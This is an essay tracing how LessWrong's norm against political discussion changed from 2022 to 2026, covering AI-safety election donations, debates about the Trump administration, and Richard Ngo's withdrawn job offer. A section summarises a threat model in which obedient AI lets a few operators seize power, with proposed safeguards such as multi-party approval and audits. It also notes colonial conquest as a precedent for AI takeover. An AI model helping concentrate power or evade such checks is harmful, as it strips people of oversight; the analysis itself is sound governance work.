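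It is harder to tell whether a lack of money held the subject back. If it did, attention should have grown once funders took an interest. Longview, a grantmaking organization, has since asked for research proposals on extreme power concentration, but according to the 2026 post, perhaps a dozen people work on the problem full-time. That suggests a shortage of something besides money, though new grants also take a few years to produce researchers.

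The norm has little direct evidence behind it compared with these explanations. None of the three texts blames it, and no reader in the two long threads used it against Christiano or Critch. Critch did blame it two months later, but as one of several causes, and he was less confident of this than of the neglect itself. If LessWrong users had taken the essay in its widest sense, as a warning against politics as a subject, someone should have objected when a post about captured regulators and deceptive legislation received 437 points.

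The three texts are a weak test of any narrower claim, however, because they all comply with the norm. Christiano writes about Alice and Bob, Critch writes about countries named by letters, and neither accuses a party or a politician. Readers welcomed the texts, which shows that LessWrong accepted abstract analysis of failing institutions. It doesn't show how readers would have treated a post that named the regulators and said who had captured them.

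The abstraction also made the arguments harder to assess. Ngo lost confidence in Christiano's scenario because he couldn't tell what the automated systems were supposed to be doing. Christiano kept asking Critch for one concrete example of a company decision that would harm the company's own shareholders. Wei Dai had predicted this kind of difficulty when he criticized premature abstraction. But the norm may not have caused the abstraction. Christiano said he stayed general because any precise prediction of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. People who write about technology that doesn't exist yet also have few real cases to use.

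### Power concentration and present governments

By 2025 and 2026, writers on LessWrong had begun to treat the concentration of power as a danger that would remain even if alignment succeeded. In a 2026 post, a writer who works on the problem at an organization called EuroSafeAI assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want and asks who the operators will be. The writer uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds, and argues that AI could concentrate all four. Workers now receive about 55 percent of national income, for example, and as AI replaces them, more of that income will go to the much smaller group of people who own capital. Governments would then collect less tax from wages and depend more on a few rich sources of revenue, as oil states do, and the writer notes that oil states don't have a good political record.

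This post draws on political science far more than the three earlier texts do. The writer cites research on why democracies survive, including Adam Przeworski's finding that no democracy richer than Argentina in 1975 had ever fallen, but doubts that this still holds after events in Turkey. The writer also uses studies of how dictators protect themselves from coups to look for ways to protect institutions from rulers who have obedient machines and no longer need other people's cooperation. The writer proposes requiring several parties to approve any major action, building AI that follows the law rather than just its operator, and auditing systems so that outsiders can detect a seizure of power.

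The post is still mostly about governments in general. It mentions the United States because of its share of the world economy, and an FBI official only as an example of someone with political power but little fame. The writer doesn't discuss any current leader or party, or say which governments are most at risk. The writer suspects that policy work would help most, but says their own background is more technical.

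LessWrong users treated a real institution in much the same way in a 2025 discussion about whether AI could help society coordinate. A user called Raymond said that people are less than perfect at keeping institutions under control. Another user replied with the example of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which pursues high employment and stable prices within the law. This user thought that anyone who built an AI with the same powers and the same restraint would deserve credit for solving alignment. The comparison is illuminating, but neither user mentioned who appoints the Fed's governors or how a president might put pressure on them, although the Fed's restraint depends on both.

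The remedies in the 2026 post raise the same kind of question. Suppose a parliament bars AI systems from directing troops without the consent of three officials. Somebody then has to find out whether all three owe their jobs to the same leader, whether the courts would back one who refused, and whether anyone at the ministry can tell if the software has broken the rule. The answers would differ between the United States and Turkey, and a new government could change them within a year.

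## Election donations and arguments about the Trump administration, 2022 to 2026

Writers on LessWrong began naming politicians once American elections started to affect AI policy. In 2012 a user had predicted that the community would discuss politics if Congress ever took up a bill on friendly AI. Something similar happened in October 2025, when a LessWrong user publicly asked others to donate to a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Three months later, one of the site's moderators wrote about how to organize resistance to President Donald Trump.

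### Carrick Flynn's campaign, 2022

Effective altruists had already tried electoral politics in 2022, when Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance, ran for the US House of Representatives in Oregon. His supporters appealed for donations on the EA Forum, mostly stressing his plans to prevent pandemics. A super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with the candidate, spent more than $10 million supporting him. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year. Flynn finished a distant second in the Democratic primary.

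One donor writes in *Coming around to political donations* that a lack of funding was not why Flynn lost. The donor's main lesson was to find out early whether voters like a candidate, and to look for someone who has already won a local election. The donor was still willing to give to candidates, but found no compelling opportunity until friends began discussing the subject again in fall 2025.

Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong moderator who posts as Raemon, also gave to Flynn, and felt "skeezy" about it. He explained why in *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (2025). He had heard a circular argument that Flynn was an effective altruist, so it would be good to have him in office. Money was plentiful at the time, and Arnold heard people say openly that anyone who claimed to care about the right causes could get some. He more or less agreed with the case for Flynn but would not have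 defended it in public, though he doesn't say that LessWrong's norm was the reason. He says that political goals require many people to move in lockstep, which rationalists hate for good reason, and that his solution was to give the money and feel bad.

### Alex Bores's campaign, 2025 to 2026

The case for Alex Bores was much more detailed. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025) recommended giving him the legal maximum of $7,000. It was posted on 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his campaign for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores, a Democrat in the New York legislature, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill covering companies that spend more than $100 million training an AI model. The bill required them to follow a safety plan and report dangerous incidents to the state, and forbade them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing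 or seriously injuring a hundred people, or of doing a billion dollars of damage. The governor signed a changed version that December.

Neyman explained how the bill had passed. In New York, a bill comes to a vote only if the leaders of the two chambers allow it, and technology companies were lobbying hard against it and implicitly threatening to spend money against legislators who helped. Bores had built up enough goodwill with the leaders to get a vote anyway. Alexander's essay on Moloch and Yudkowsky's book on failing institutions leave out this kind of knowledge, which Neyman supplied because he wanted readers to support Bores.

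He also showed how he estimated the value of a donation. He guessed that the campaign could gain one vote for every $300 it spent on advertising, so 1,000 votes would cost $300,000. He put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 percent, so raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point would cost about $190,000. Neyman thought money given on the first day was worth two and a half times as much, because early success attracts endorsements. After adjusting slightly for the extra spending it might provoke from opponents, he estimated $85,000 per percentage point, with even odds that the true figure was between $40,000 and $170,000.

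His estimate of what Bores would accomplish was shakier. He thought that wise US decisions about AI would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points compared with unwise ones. He also thought that Congress accounted for a tenth of those decisions and that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better at them. He doubled the result because Bores might go on to hold higher office, and got a reduction in risk of about 1 in 5,000. The 2 percent is a guess about how much one new member can influence 534 others, and if the true figure were 0.2 percent, the reduction would be about 1 in 50,000.

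Because Neyman published his assumptions, other people could check them. *Epistemic spot check*, on the EA Forum, praised him for making such an estimate and set out to test it. In April, Neyman (2026) wrote in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that a $3,500 donation would now raise Bores's chances by a little over 0.01 percentage points. A reader noticed that his October figures implied about 0.04 and asked why the number had fallen. Neyman expanded a footnote to explain that donations on the first day had been worth more and that heavy spending by everyone had made each further dollar less useful.

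Neyman also warned that political donations are public. He believed the Trump administration was probably rejecting some job applicants because they had given to Democrats. He therefore advised a typical technical safety researcher to donate, but not a junior policy researcher in Washington who had never given to a candidate and might want a government job. One commenter on Neyman's October post objected that effective altruists were far too paranoid about such risks. If Neyman was right, people who studied AI policy had a reason unrelated to LessWrong to keep their party preferences quiet.

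Much of the fundraising was private. Neyman said he could reveal little about other political opportunities because most were sensitive. In April he offered more detailed recommendations to people who filled in a form. Arnold said in a comment that over the previous year, organizers had coordinated hundreds of donors by circulating documents and sending private messages to thousands of people. They kept this work private so that rival politicians could not prepare. LessWrong readers could therefore examine the case for Bores closely, but not the whole program that included him.

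In November 2025, Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, named Bores its main target. Its donors include OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By April the PAC had spent about $2.5 million on attack ads. Neyman nevertheless raised his estimate of Bores's chances from 20 to 30 percent, in several small steps. He believed the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him favorable national coverage. He thought the group wanted credit for a defeat that was likely anyway, to scare other politicians away from supporting AI safety. His contacts in Washington told him this tactic was working.

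A week before the vote, Fortune (2026) reported that the group had spent more than $7 million. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* reports that the total eventually reached $8 million, and that Public First Action, a super PAC linked to the AI company Anthropic, spent around $11 million supporting Bores. Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, whom the retiring congressman had backed. Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that Lasher had 39 percent and Bores 35 with 85 percent of the vote counted. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* quotes Bores's concession speech, in which he said he hadn't entered the race "to make a point about AI."

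Bores did much better than Flynn and exceeded the 25 percent of the vote that Neyman had guessed in October. In April, Neyman estimated that $3,500 in donations would gain about five votes, or $700 per vote. If 90,000 people voted, as he had expected, a four-point gap was about 3,600 votes, and closing it at that rate would have cost another $2.5 million.

The result is weak evidence about whether AI money can win elections. Bores lost even though the larger of the two AI groups supported him, and Lasher had strong local backing regardless of what Leading the Future did. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against reading the result as a simple victory for Leading the Future, or as a sign that candidates would now avoid AI safety. A later Fortune report (2026) counted 35 elections in which AI groups had spent a total of over $50 million, and concluded that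 the companies were getting very little in return.

### Arnold's proposal for watchdogs

Arnold gave Bores $7,000 and was willing to defend the donation publicly, unlike his donation to Flynn. He was not confident that Bores's advocates would have noticed if Bores were a sociopath. But Bores had passed a reasonable-looking bill against powerful opposition, which showed that he had acted on his stated beliefs at least once. In his December 2025 post, Arnold asked how people with similar goals could support candidates regularly without becoming less honest.

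Arnold began with ways that AI regulation could fail. A new agency might become what Mowshowitz calls a moral maze, where officials hand out favors that have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Its experts might be trustworthy but wrong about which controls would work. It might start well but be too rigid to make good decisions twenty years later. Its supporters might never win enough allies to create it, or might win them by settling for a goal only superficially similar to their own. Arnold considered both institutional decay and coalition politics because he wanted to get something done.

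Arnold's main fear was what he called mutual reputation alliances, in which people recommend each other and say nothing bad about each other. To judge whether a politician keeps promises, a donor needs to hear from people who have worked with them, but those people are often in the alliance, or fear retaliation or a libel suit. A campaign volunteer who hears something damaging in confidence also has to keep quiet, and may start discouraging friends from asking questions. Arnold thought this pressure to keep quiet would spread from politicians to LessWrong users, because the same people would be raising money and discussing ideas. He added that people in such an alliance may not notice its effect on their beliefs unless they actively look for it.

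Arnold wanted watchdogs to investigate candidates while the fundraising was still private, share their findings with potential donors, and publish an account afterward so that everyone could check their judgment. He thought the best evidence was a record of passing a useful bill or taking a stand on principle that hurt the candidate politically. A public promise was weaker evidence, and sensible remarks in private were the bare minimum. He also wanted watchdogs to report facts separately from conclusions, so that a reader who cares about AI but not animal welfare could use their work.

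He thought watchdogs should not also rally donors, and should work as individuals because colleagues in an organization feel pressure to protect each other's reputations. He wanted some of them to watch the whole network, in case many small compromises turned it into an ordinary political bloc. He also suggested prediction markets on whether candidates would keep their word.

A commenter asked who would check the watchdogs, and said that any system depends at some point on shared values. Arnold answered that readers would spot-check the published accounts, and that the system only had to be good enough to justify more donations. The accounts would help a donor decide whom to trust next time, but they would appear only after the private fundraising, too late for the first donors. Readers also couldn't easily check a claim that rested on an anonymous source.

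Another commenter doubted that voters punish politicians for breaking promises. Someone replied with the example of Britain's Liberal Democrats, who promised before the 2010 election to oppose higher university fees, helped a coalition government triple them, and fell from 57 seats to 8 at the next election. The same person acknowledged that voters may also have been punishing the party for the government's spending cuts.

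### Which political posts Arnold accepted

Arnold also said he had no objection to political posts on LessWrong arguing that a candidate or project would have good or bad consequences, but he objected to posts that try to change what users feel they may think or say there. He accepted posts *about* what is acceptable, though he admitted that the difference between these and posts that try to change it could be subtle.

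Neyman's appeal for Bores is the permitted kind, since it gives reasons and numbers and asks readers who see serious drawbacks to leave a comment. A post saying that no decent person could refuse to donate to Bores would not be permitted. Arnold's example of a post that made him wary was a statement of support for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. LessWrong had at one point decorated its home page with the book's theme. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman was glad to see people encouraged to read the book, but uneasy that the site seemed to endorse its message.

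When a reader pointed out that people must be free to argue for new norms, Arnold agreed that he had overstated his rule. He changed the post to object to more specific tactics, such as shaming people without giving arguments or creating a false impression of consensus. He said such posts would not get onto the front page, and moderators might rebuke a writer who harmed the site's culture. He added that he had not shown the post to the rest of the team and spoke only for himself.

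In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky asked writers to leave out even a true accusation against a party when they could make their point without it. Arnold would let them make the accusation if they argued for it, but he shared Yudkowsky's worry about readers who feel unwelcome to disagree.

### Posts about the Trump administration, January 2026

Arnold had long defended LessWrong's taboo on politics, so his posts of January 2026 are a clear example of how the norm changed. On 11 January he published *Strong, bipartisan leadership for resistance to Trump*, which he had written for Facebook and Twitter, where most of his readers were Democrats.

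Arnold wrote that he was not yet working seriously against the administration. Doing so was one of seven projects he might devote the year to, but he saw no obvious way to help and thought AI was much more neglected. He said that roughly half the country already thought Trump was dangerous, while far fewer people understood what AI was about to do. If he did take up the cause, he would look for one leader who could respond as quickly as the administration acted, perhaps a Democrat with a Republican second-in-command. He told liberals that they would have to win over Republicans and put defending the Constitution ahead of their usual agenda.

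A commenter replied with arguments he had heard from Republicans. In their view, their opponents had already turned the justice system into a weapon, and following those opponents' idea of due process now meant cooperating with someone who never cooperates back. For most of the complaints about Trump, he cited a precedent, such as Eisenhower's mass deportations. He expected readers to downvote him and warned them against making LessWrong "a partisan colony."

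One person who replied found most of the commenter's points defensible, but said that threatening to take territory from an ally had no precedent and was far worse than the Ronald Reagan joke the commenter had compared it to. A libertarian accepted many of the precedents but said they didn't excuse anything. Another user assured the commenter that LessWrong rewards polite disagreement backed by evidence. But someone else said that while good criticism and good cheering for the home side both get upvoted, bad criticism gets downvoted and bad cheering often gets a few upvotes. If that is accurate, a careful conservative could do well on LessWrong, but a careless one would be penalized where a careless liberal would not.

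Two weeks later, in *What’s a good methodology for “is Trump unusual about executive overreach* (2026), Arnold and the user Elizabeth asked how to find out whether Trump really was unusual. They worried that they lived in a bubble that would supply endless alarming stories whether or not anything exceptional was happening. Arnold proposed to run about 250 AI agents, each searching one year of American history for incidents such as a president ignoring a court order. The agents would record each incident and its source in a spreadsheet, and other agents would remove duplicates and quote the key passage. He would also count executive orders, pardons, and troop deployments that Congress had not authorized, and compare presidents' wealth before and after office. He wanted to settle the method and write down predictions before he saw any results.

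Readers who were sympathetic to Trump, or at least to his supporters, objected that the chosen measures came from his critics' list of complaints. One said that Trump's appeal was his promise to fight corrupt institutions, so a count of his conflicts with them would prove nothing to his voters. The same reader said that supporters see the press as a participant in the fight and so don't accept news reports as neutral evidence. Others thought AI models lean left. One suggested having a model judge recent news stories, first as published and then with Biden's name in place of Trump's. A change in its judgments might reveal bias, although a human would have to remove stories that no longer made sense after the swap.

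Some objections did not depend on anyone's politics. One reader said the method was like asking which presidents had lied under oath. That would make Bill Clinton the most corrupt, because he lied about an affair, and would miss scandals like Teapot Dome, in which a cabinet member took bribes to lease out the navy's oil reserves. Another reader doubted that any president had openly defied the Supreme Court. This reader said that presidents who lose usually try again under a different law, and that an AI searching for defiance might count that too. A third pointed out that news archives record what reporters thought worth covering, which varies over time.

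Others objected that the comparison was too lenient on everyone. They argued that if each president keeps the powers the last one seized and adds a few more, then showing that Trump fits the trend shows only that the trend is bad. One of them cited the Obama administration's claim that it could order the killing of an American citizen abroad without justifying it in court.

The thread changed a few minds slightly, which opponents of political discussion say it seldom does. Arnold conceded that the post's framing would not engage Trump's active supporters. After a reader suggested measuring capital flight, Elizabeth checked figures for foreign investment. The decline looked like the continuation of an earlier trend, and she said she had become slightly less worried about the economy under Trump. A user who had protested that LessWrong was a "marvelously politics-free space" later called that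 an overreaction, though he still feared that political quarrels would spread.

Raemon's list of posts shows 82 points and 86 comments for the resistance post, and 53 points and 60 comments for the one on method. His February call for a march against building superintelligence received 165 points. The written rules would put both Trump posts on his personal blog, since neither is timeless or nonpartisan, but the list doesn't show how the moderators classified them. If only the march post appeared on the front page, that could explain much of the difference in points. None of the posts he published between the march post and 10 August mentions Trump in its title.

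### What the norm did to the conversation

Some readers complained that these posts took the danger from Trump for granted. Arnold's explanation suggests that the norm indirectly contributed to this. He said that he and his colleagues had been discussing the administration in person and in private chat groups because they mostly didn't discuss politics on LessWrong. By the time one of them had something to post, the group had already agreed on the background, and writing it out would have taken a lot of work. He thought the private groups were worse filter bubbles than LessWrong.

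On this account, the norm had moved influential users' thinking about a failing government to places where nobody outside their circle could correct it. That fits Wei Dai's warning in 2019 that people who can't see the original case can't find the mistake in an argument about it. The account deserves some caution because it is one moderator's recollection and he was defending his own post, but he was also describing a drawback of a norm he had helped enforce.

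The complaint was fair even on his explanation, because a post that assumes agreement only to save time can still create the false consensus that Arnold had warned against a month earlier. One user thought the site had changed quickly. By his recollection, readers had downvoted detailed criticism of Trump five months before, but now assumed that most users opposed Trump.

### The case against advocacy

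The most persistent critic in the January thread argued that it didn't matter whether Trump was exceptionally bad. If users may break a norm whenever a political opponent is bad enough, he said, the people who work themselves into the greatest rage get the most freedom to break it. A user who disagreed asked whether he would still forbid discussion if Satan were president and killing a million people a day. The critic answered that thousands were dying in Sudan and LessWrong had managed without being full of posts about it.

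His argument about incentives is sound, because a rule can't protect anyone from people with strong feelings if those feelings are enough to set it aside. But the comparison with Sudan assumes that the subject has no special bearing on LessWrong's purpose. American presidents decide how the government treats the companies that build AI, and someone trying to influence those decisions can't ignore how the president uses his power. The critic's rule would also prevent users from finding out through discussion that they had exaggerated the threat, as Elizabeth did in a small way.

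Other opponents of advocacy worried about honesty more than civility. In an earlier LessWrong discussion about political action on AI, one user predicted that a community that spent most of its time on advocacy would quickly lose its ability to think clearly. He thought young people in particular should not spend their first years in the field persuading others. He said that people who want political power are often tempted to exaggerate or mislead, and that when they give in, they drive away honest members and confuse everyone about what the AI problem is.

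Someone asked why the community could not sacrifice a little integrity to save the world and recover it afterward. The user answered with a thought experiment in which Gandhi takes a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. He then objects less to taking a second pill, and so on. Similarly, a campaigner who bends the truth once may care less about doing it again, so there may be nobody left who wants to recover the lost integrity. The user added that people would still have to solve the technical problem of alignment, which requires all the clear thinking they can get. Another participant said that people give power to those they trust not to abuse it, so a reputation for honesty is useful in politics too.

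The Bores campaign offers limited evidence on whether advocacy makes people less honest. Neyman lowered his public estimate of a donation's value while he was still asking for donations, which a dishonest campaigner would be unlikely to do. In October he had worried that people would be more reluctant to share arguments against giving than arguments for it, and he invited readers to email him arguments against it. But the public can't compare what organizers told donors in private appeals with what the organizers believed. If advocacy did make anyone less honest, it more likely did so in those appeals than on LessWrong.

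When Habryka published a post on what the courts could do if a president defied them, a reader said that Habryka, as head of the site, should write so that nobody could tell which party he preferred. Like some users in 2012, the reader feared that one side would gradually leave until zealots from the other dominated the site. Habryka shared the concern, but he thought it would be bad conduct for people to hide their opinions systematically. He thought they should state their opinions and try hard to be fair.

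The risk is greater for AI policy than for the website, because laws need votes to pass. Flynn and Bores were both Democrats, as was Scott Wiener, a California legislator whose congressional campaign Neyman ranked just below Bores's. A commenter on Arnold's coalition post asked Wiener's admirers whether they would give money to a group that proudly endorsed a Republican who reliably voted for AI safety bills but was Wiener's opposite on every other issue. Many would refuse, and conservatives have the same reason to avoid a group that endorses Wiener.

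To prevent this, *Making a conservative case for alignment* advised people in 2024 to build honest relationships with Republican policymakers around shared values, without feigning allegiance. An advocate who talked to Republican congressional staffers in 2025 found them open to reducing catastrophic risks from AI and waiting to learn the administration's position. He had long urged AI safety groups to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. A person whose only recorded political donation went to Bores will have a harder time asking Republicans to sponsor a bill.

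## Richard Ngo's call for political thinking and a withdrawn job offer, 2025 to 2026

Richard Ngo thinks AI safety groups were losing Republican support long before anyone asked LessWrong users to donate to Bores. He says that if the field had insisted on open truth-seeking a decade ago, people in AI governance would have been less likely to side with the Democrats in a way that alienated Trump's supporters. Ngo worked on alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI before he became an independent researcher. In March 2025 he published a talk urging people in AI safety to think about politics and society. He says an alignment organization offered him a job in 2026 and then withdrew the offer because of political opinions he had expressed in public.

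### The third wave

Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, told effective altruists that they had entered a third wave, in which the habits of a start-up or a charity could do harm. People who start a company can assume that the rest of the world will stay much the same while they build, but people who want to change how the US government treats AI can't, because everyone else with an interest in the outcome will respond. Ngo's 2026 history of the field also describes three waves, defined by whom the community was trying to win over: Silicon Valley, then machine learning researchers, then the US government.

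Ngo's main cautionary example was the environmental movement. He argued that environmentalists had worsened climate change by blocking nuclear power, and had done further harm by opposing geoengineering and golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He credited them with steering money into solar power, and asked his audience to take all of this about 80 percent as strongly as he said it. A commenter objected that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing climate change. The objection is fair, but Ngo's warning depends only on the weaker claim that a popular, well-meaning movement made some of its own problems worse.

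In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) had already explained how influence can backfire. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking," meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favors job applicants who worry about AI risk. Outsiders judge a policy partly by who gains power from it, because they can't see motives and a selfish group would offer the same justifications.

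Suppose a safety group persuades a government to license large AI models, and the licensing office then hires several of the group's members. Those members may care only about preventing a disaster, but a programmer who publishes free models sees that the people who proposed the rule now decide whether he may publish. He campaigns against their next proposal without reading it. The group concludes that outsiders are unreasonable and seeks more control, which makes more enemies. Ngo advised informing the public, supporting competent decision-makers even if they don't yet worry about AI, and making contributions that help if the wider world cooperates.

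A later reviewer gave the post a score of zero and thought Ngo had greatly underestimated how hard the American electoral system makes it to keep a prominent issue from dividing people by party. If that is right, AI safety will become more partisan as voters pay more attention to it, however modestly its supporters behave, and supporters will have to choose between attention and broad support. This is a serious objection to Ngo's advice, but it is also a reason to study politics.

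In the talk, Ngo recommended the history and philosophy of science. He also used the US Constitution, which is meant to prevent both anarchy and the concentration of power, as a model for AI governance. He thought an agency that only approves or vetoes AI systems would not be enough, because each side would fear what the other might do with it. He wanted checks and balances that both sides could trust, and suggested that governments might use AI to supply a neutral opinion in a political conflict. He also wanted people with good character in charge, rather than people driven by guilt and a sense that they personally must save the world.

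### Objections to the talk

Arnold agreed with much of the talk but didn't find it a compelling argument for its conclusion. He said that telling people to be virtuous doesn't tell them what to do, because it matters a great deal which virtues they have. He thought environmentalists had been interested in virtue but had lacked some particular virtues. His objection is strong, because an activist who blocks a reactor may be brave, honest and generous and still fail to compare the reactor with the coal plant that would run in its place.

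Ngo had described Elon Musk as wanting to spread control over information widely. Another commenter accused Ngo of believing Musk's propaganda and cited news reports about censorship of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company. Habryka offered a bet at even odds that within a year Musk would clearly enact and endorse censorship of criticism of himself or the Trump administration. Ngo conceded that he should have separated a group's political platform from his own view of what its members really want. He guessed that Musk would favor decentralization until he could centralize power himself.

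Ngo had highlighted a chart on which the US economy grew 55 percent between 2000 and 2022 and the European Union's grew 35 percent. A reader on the EA Forum pointed out that the US population had grown about 20 percent in that time and the EU's about 5 percent. Growth per person was therefore about 29 percent in both places (1.55/1.20 and 1.35/1.05), so the gap on the chart gave no reason to think that European regulation had made people less productive.

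The reader soon had to revise part of his comment, though not his point about population. He had added that productivity in the United States, France and Germany had long moved closely together, and someone replied with reports that the euro area had fallen well behind since 1995. He checked further and found that sources agree that output per hour in the EU is now about 82 percent of the American level, but disagree about whether it was 74 or 95 percent in the mid-1990s. He later attributed the disagreement to different ways of adjusting for prices.

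Readers could correct Ngo because he had named countries and shown figures. Wei Dai claimed that discussing actual issues has this benefit. Ngo also planned to pay for research on political questions, but an EA Forum user worried that he would be paying people to tell him what he already believed. Ngo called the complaint fair and said it was roughly why he had not yet offered the money.

The talk has 99 points on LessWrong and appears on the front page, though it discusses Republicans, Musk and university diversity programs. The moderators evidently didn't think those subjects disqualified a talk about AI safety.

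### The offer from Resolution

Resolution, an alignment organization formerly called Sequent, offered Ngo a job as a staff research scientist. He would have worked on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for anything, human or machine, to have beliefs and pursue goals. Ngo signed the offer, then told Jesse Hoogland, one of his interviewers, about a politics curriculum he had created. Ngo suggested running it again before he started the job so that nobody would mistake it for Resolution's work.

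Hoogland noted some controversial parts of the curriculum and set up a meeting. Ngo expected to be asked not to run the curriculum, but Hoogland and his colleague Dan Murfet told him they wanted to withdraw the offer. Ngo later learned from Geoffrey Irving, who was also involved in the decision, that Irving was more concerned about Ngo's Twitter posts. According to Ngo, Irving hoped to hire academics who were new to alignment and feared that such posts would put them off, though Ngo didn't get the sense that anyone in particular had said so. Irving told Ngo he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing posts.

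The curriculum's topics include racial differences in IQ, anti-white racism and the growing proportion of women in academia. The curriculum also contains a good deal of writing by LessWrong users and some material inspired by the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. The only Twitter thread Irving cited to Ngo was one in which he compared views of nationhood, which led to an exchange with the journalist Kelsey Piper.

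This account of the decision comes only from Ngo, who had just lost the job, so Resolution's reasons are secondhand. In Resolution's favor, he says that it made the offer knowing he was somewhat controversial, when others would have rejected him earlier, and that he should have mentioned the curriculum before he accepted. But he thought the decision was wrong, both ethically and for Resolution's own purposes, and he advised others not to work there.

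### Politics as evidence about agents

Ngo's scientific argument is that the principles of agency are "scale-free," meaning they apply to agents of every size. A mind may consist of many smaller parts with different goals, much as a country consists of people and factions. If so, evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical alignment work, and technical results can improve the study of politics.

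His own research includes an example. In the standard theory, a rational agent assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility. Suppose Alice and Bob merge into one such agent, which has to divide a cake. Each cares only about the size of their own share, and a second slice is worth as much to them as the first. The merged agent's utility is a weighted average, *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*, where *A* and *B* are Alice's and Bob's shares and add up to 1. The agent does best by giving the whole cake to Alice if *w* is more than one half, and to Bob if *w* is less. At exactly one half, it is indifferent among all divisions, so it never prefers an even one.

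Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement. Ngo concludes that the standard theory lacks a way to respect each party's interests separately after the parties combine. He compares this to politics, where a merger of factions usually neglects something that one of them cared about. He also says that one part might take control of a merged mind, as a dictator can take control of a country, but that dictatorships tend to lose ground to other countries. The cake example depends on the assumption about the second slice. If each slice is worth less than the one before, a weighted average can favor sharing.

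This gives someone who studies agents a good reason to read about constitutions and power-sharing, but a much weaker reason to study race or immigration. Ngo gave Resolution other arguments for his interest in taboo subjects. He said that the colonial era is probably the best example of more capable groups taking power from less capable ones, and that discussions of AI risk would be less vague if people were less afraid to analyze it. He also said that academics' failure to take advanced AI seriously is related to how universities have changed over the last century. He thinks intellectual taboos do more harm than people expect, and he blames them for nearly all intellectuals' surprise at the populist movements of the past decade.

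Colonial history is easy to connect with AI takeover, and Ngo mentions that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has already written about the conquistadors as a precedent. The argument about universities needs more support, since researchers may have dismissed advanced AI simply because nobody had come close to building it. Ngo told Resolution that he didn't plan to spend much time on these subjects if he joined.

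### Conduct, associations and the subject of politics

Many commenters thought the dispute was about how Ngo behaved in public and whom he seemed to support, rather than whether he could study politics. One said he would worry that people would see Ngo as a representative of the organization, and that Ngo would put off employees and others it depends on. When someone guessed that the real objection was to Ngo's beliefs about race, the commenter replied that many people on LessWrong find taboo hypotheses plausible, and that he was thinking instead of attitudes, such as a willingness to repost an account called Department of Deportations.

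Several people then read the account's posts and called them bigoted or reprehensible. Ngo said he had reposted the account only once, had not known what its other posts were like, and did not endorse it as a whole. He agreed that the posts were distasteful but declined to call them reprehensible, because he thought people used such condemnations to move society toward an illiberal form of leftism. He later said that his first replies had been defensive and that he should have criticized Trump's corruption more.

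Another commenter distinguished talking to Ngo from hiring him. Ngo might do excellent research and treat his colleagues well, the commenter said, but other good candidates who didn't know him might reasonably take his posts as a bad sign and go elsewhere. Resolution could then turn him down without judging his ideas. Someone else argued that losing enough recruits would justify the decision even to a person who admires free speech.

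The argument is sound if some recruits would have objected, because losing one researcher to keep five is a reasonable trade. If none would have objected, the organization would lose a researcher and gain nothing. Resolution could have asked some of the academics it hoped to hire, but Ngo doesn't say in his account whether it did.

Other people suspected that the concern about recruits was an excuse. One argued that organizations often want to exclude political enemies, and that blaming hypothetical employees lets them do it without admitting intolerance. A reply objected that an organization with that motive would have been unlikely to make the offer. The first commenter answered that Resolution's staff had not yet seen the curriculum at that point, which matches Ngo's account. A reader who looked only at the thread about nationhood found it polite and quite tame, but another found more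 provocative reposts about race and immigration among Ngo's twenty latest items.

One commenter, who sometimes found Ngo's politics confusing, worried that Resolution was cutting itself off from about half of America. Another replied that because Resolution talks almost entirely to AI professionals, it was probably excluding at most 10 percent of its pool. A third said that Ngo was a poor stand-in for an average Republican, and that religious conservatives would bring ideas less familiar to the community. People who agreed that alignment needed more political variety could therefore still disagree about whether hiring Ngo would provide it.

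### Ngo's history of alignment

Ngo had promised a longer explanation of why the alignment community keeps failing at its own goals, and he published it as a series. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) describes a pattern he calls "jumping down the slippery slope," in which people think an outcome is inevitable and so feel free to help bring it about. His central example is an email Sam Altman sent Musk before the two helped found OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly build advanced AI, so somebody other than Google should build it first.

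Ngo says the community thought unusually clearly about AI in its early years but later gave up some of that clarity for prestige. He points to grants that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, made in 2017. MIRI, which had been warning about the danger from AI the longest, received $3.75 million, while university groups received almost $10 million and OpenAI received $30 million.

The second post, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, argues that alignment researchers then sped up the technology they feared. Their methods for training a language model on people's ratings of its answers contributed to ChatGPT. Ngo says the community couldn't stop this because its members were extremely afraid to criticize powerful people in public and too ready to treat self-serving arguments as honest mistakes. Ngo emphasizes the fear of offending powerful people, whereas Critch had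 suspected in 2021 that fear of being manipulated kept people from thinking about power.

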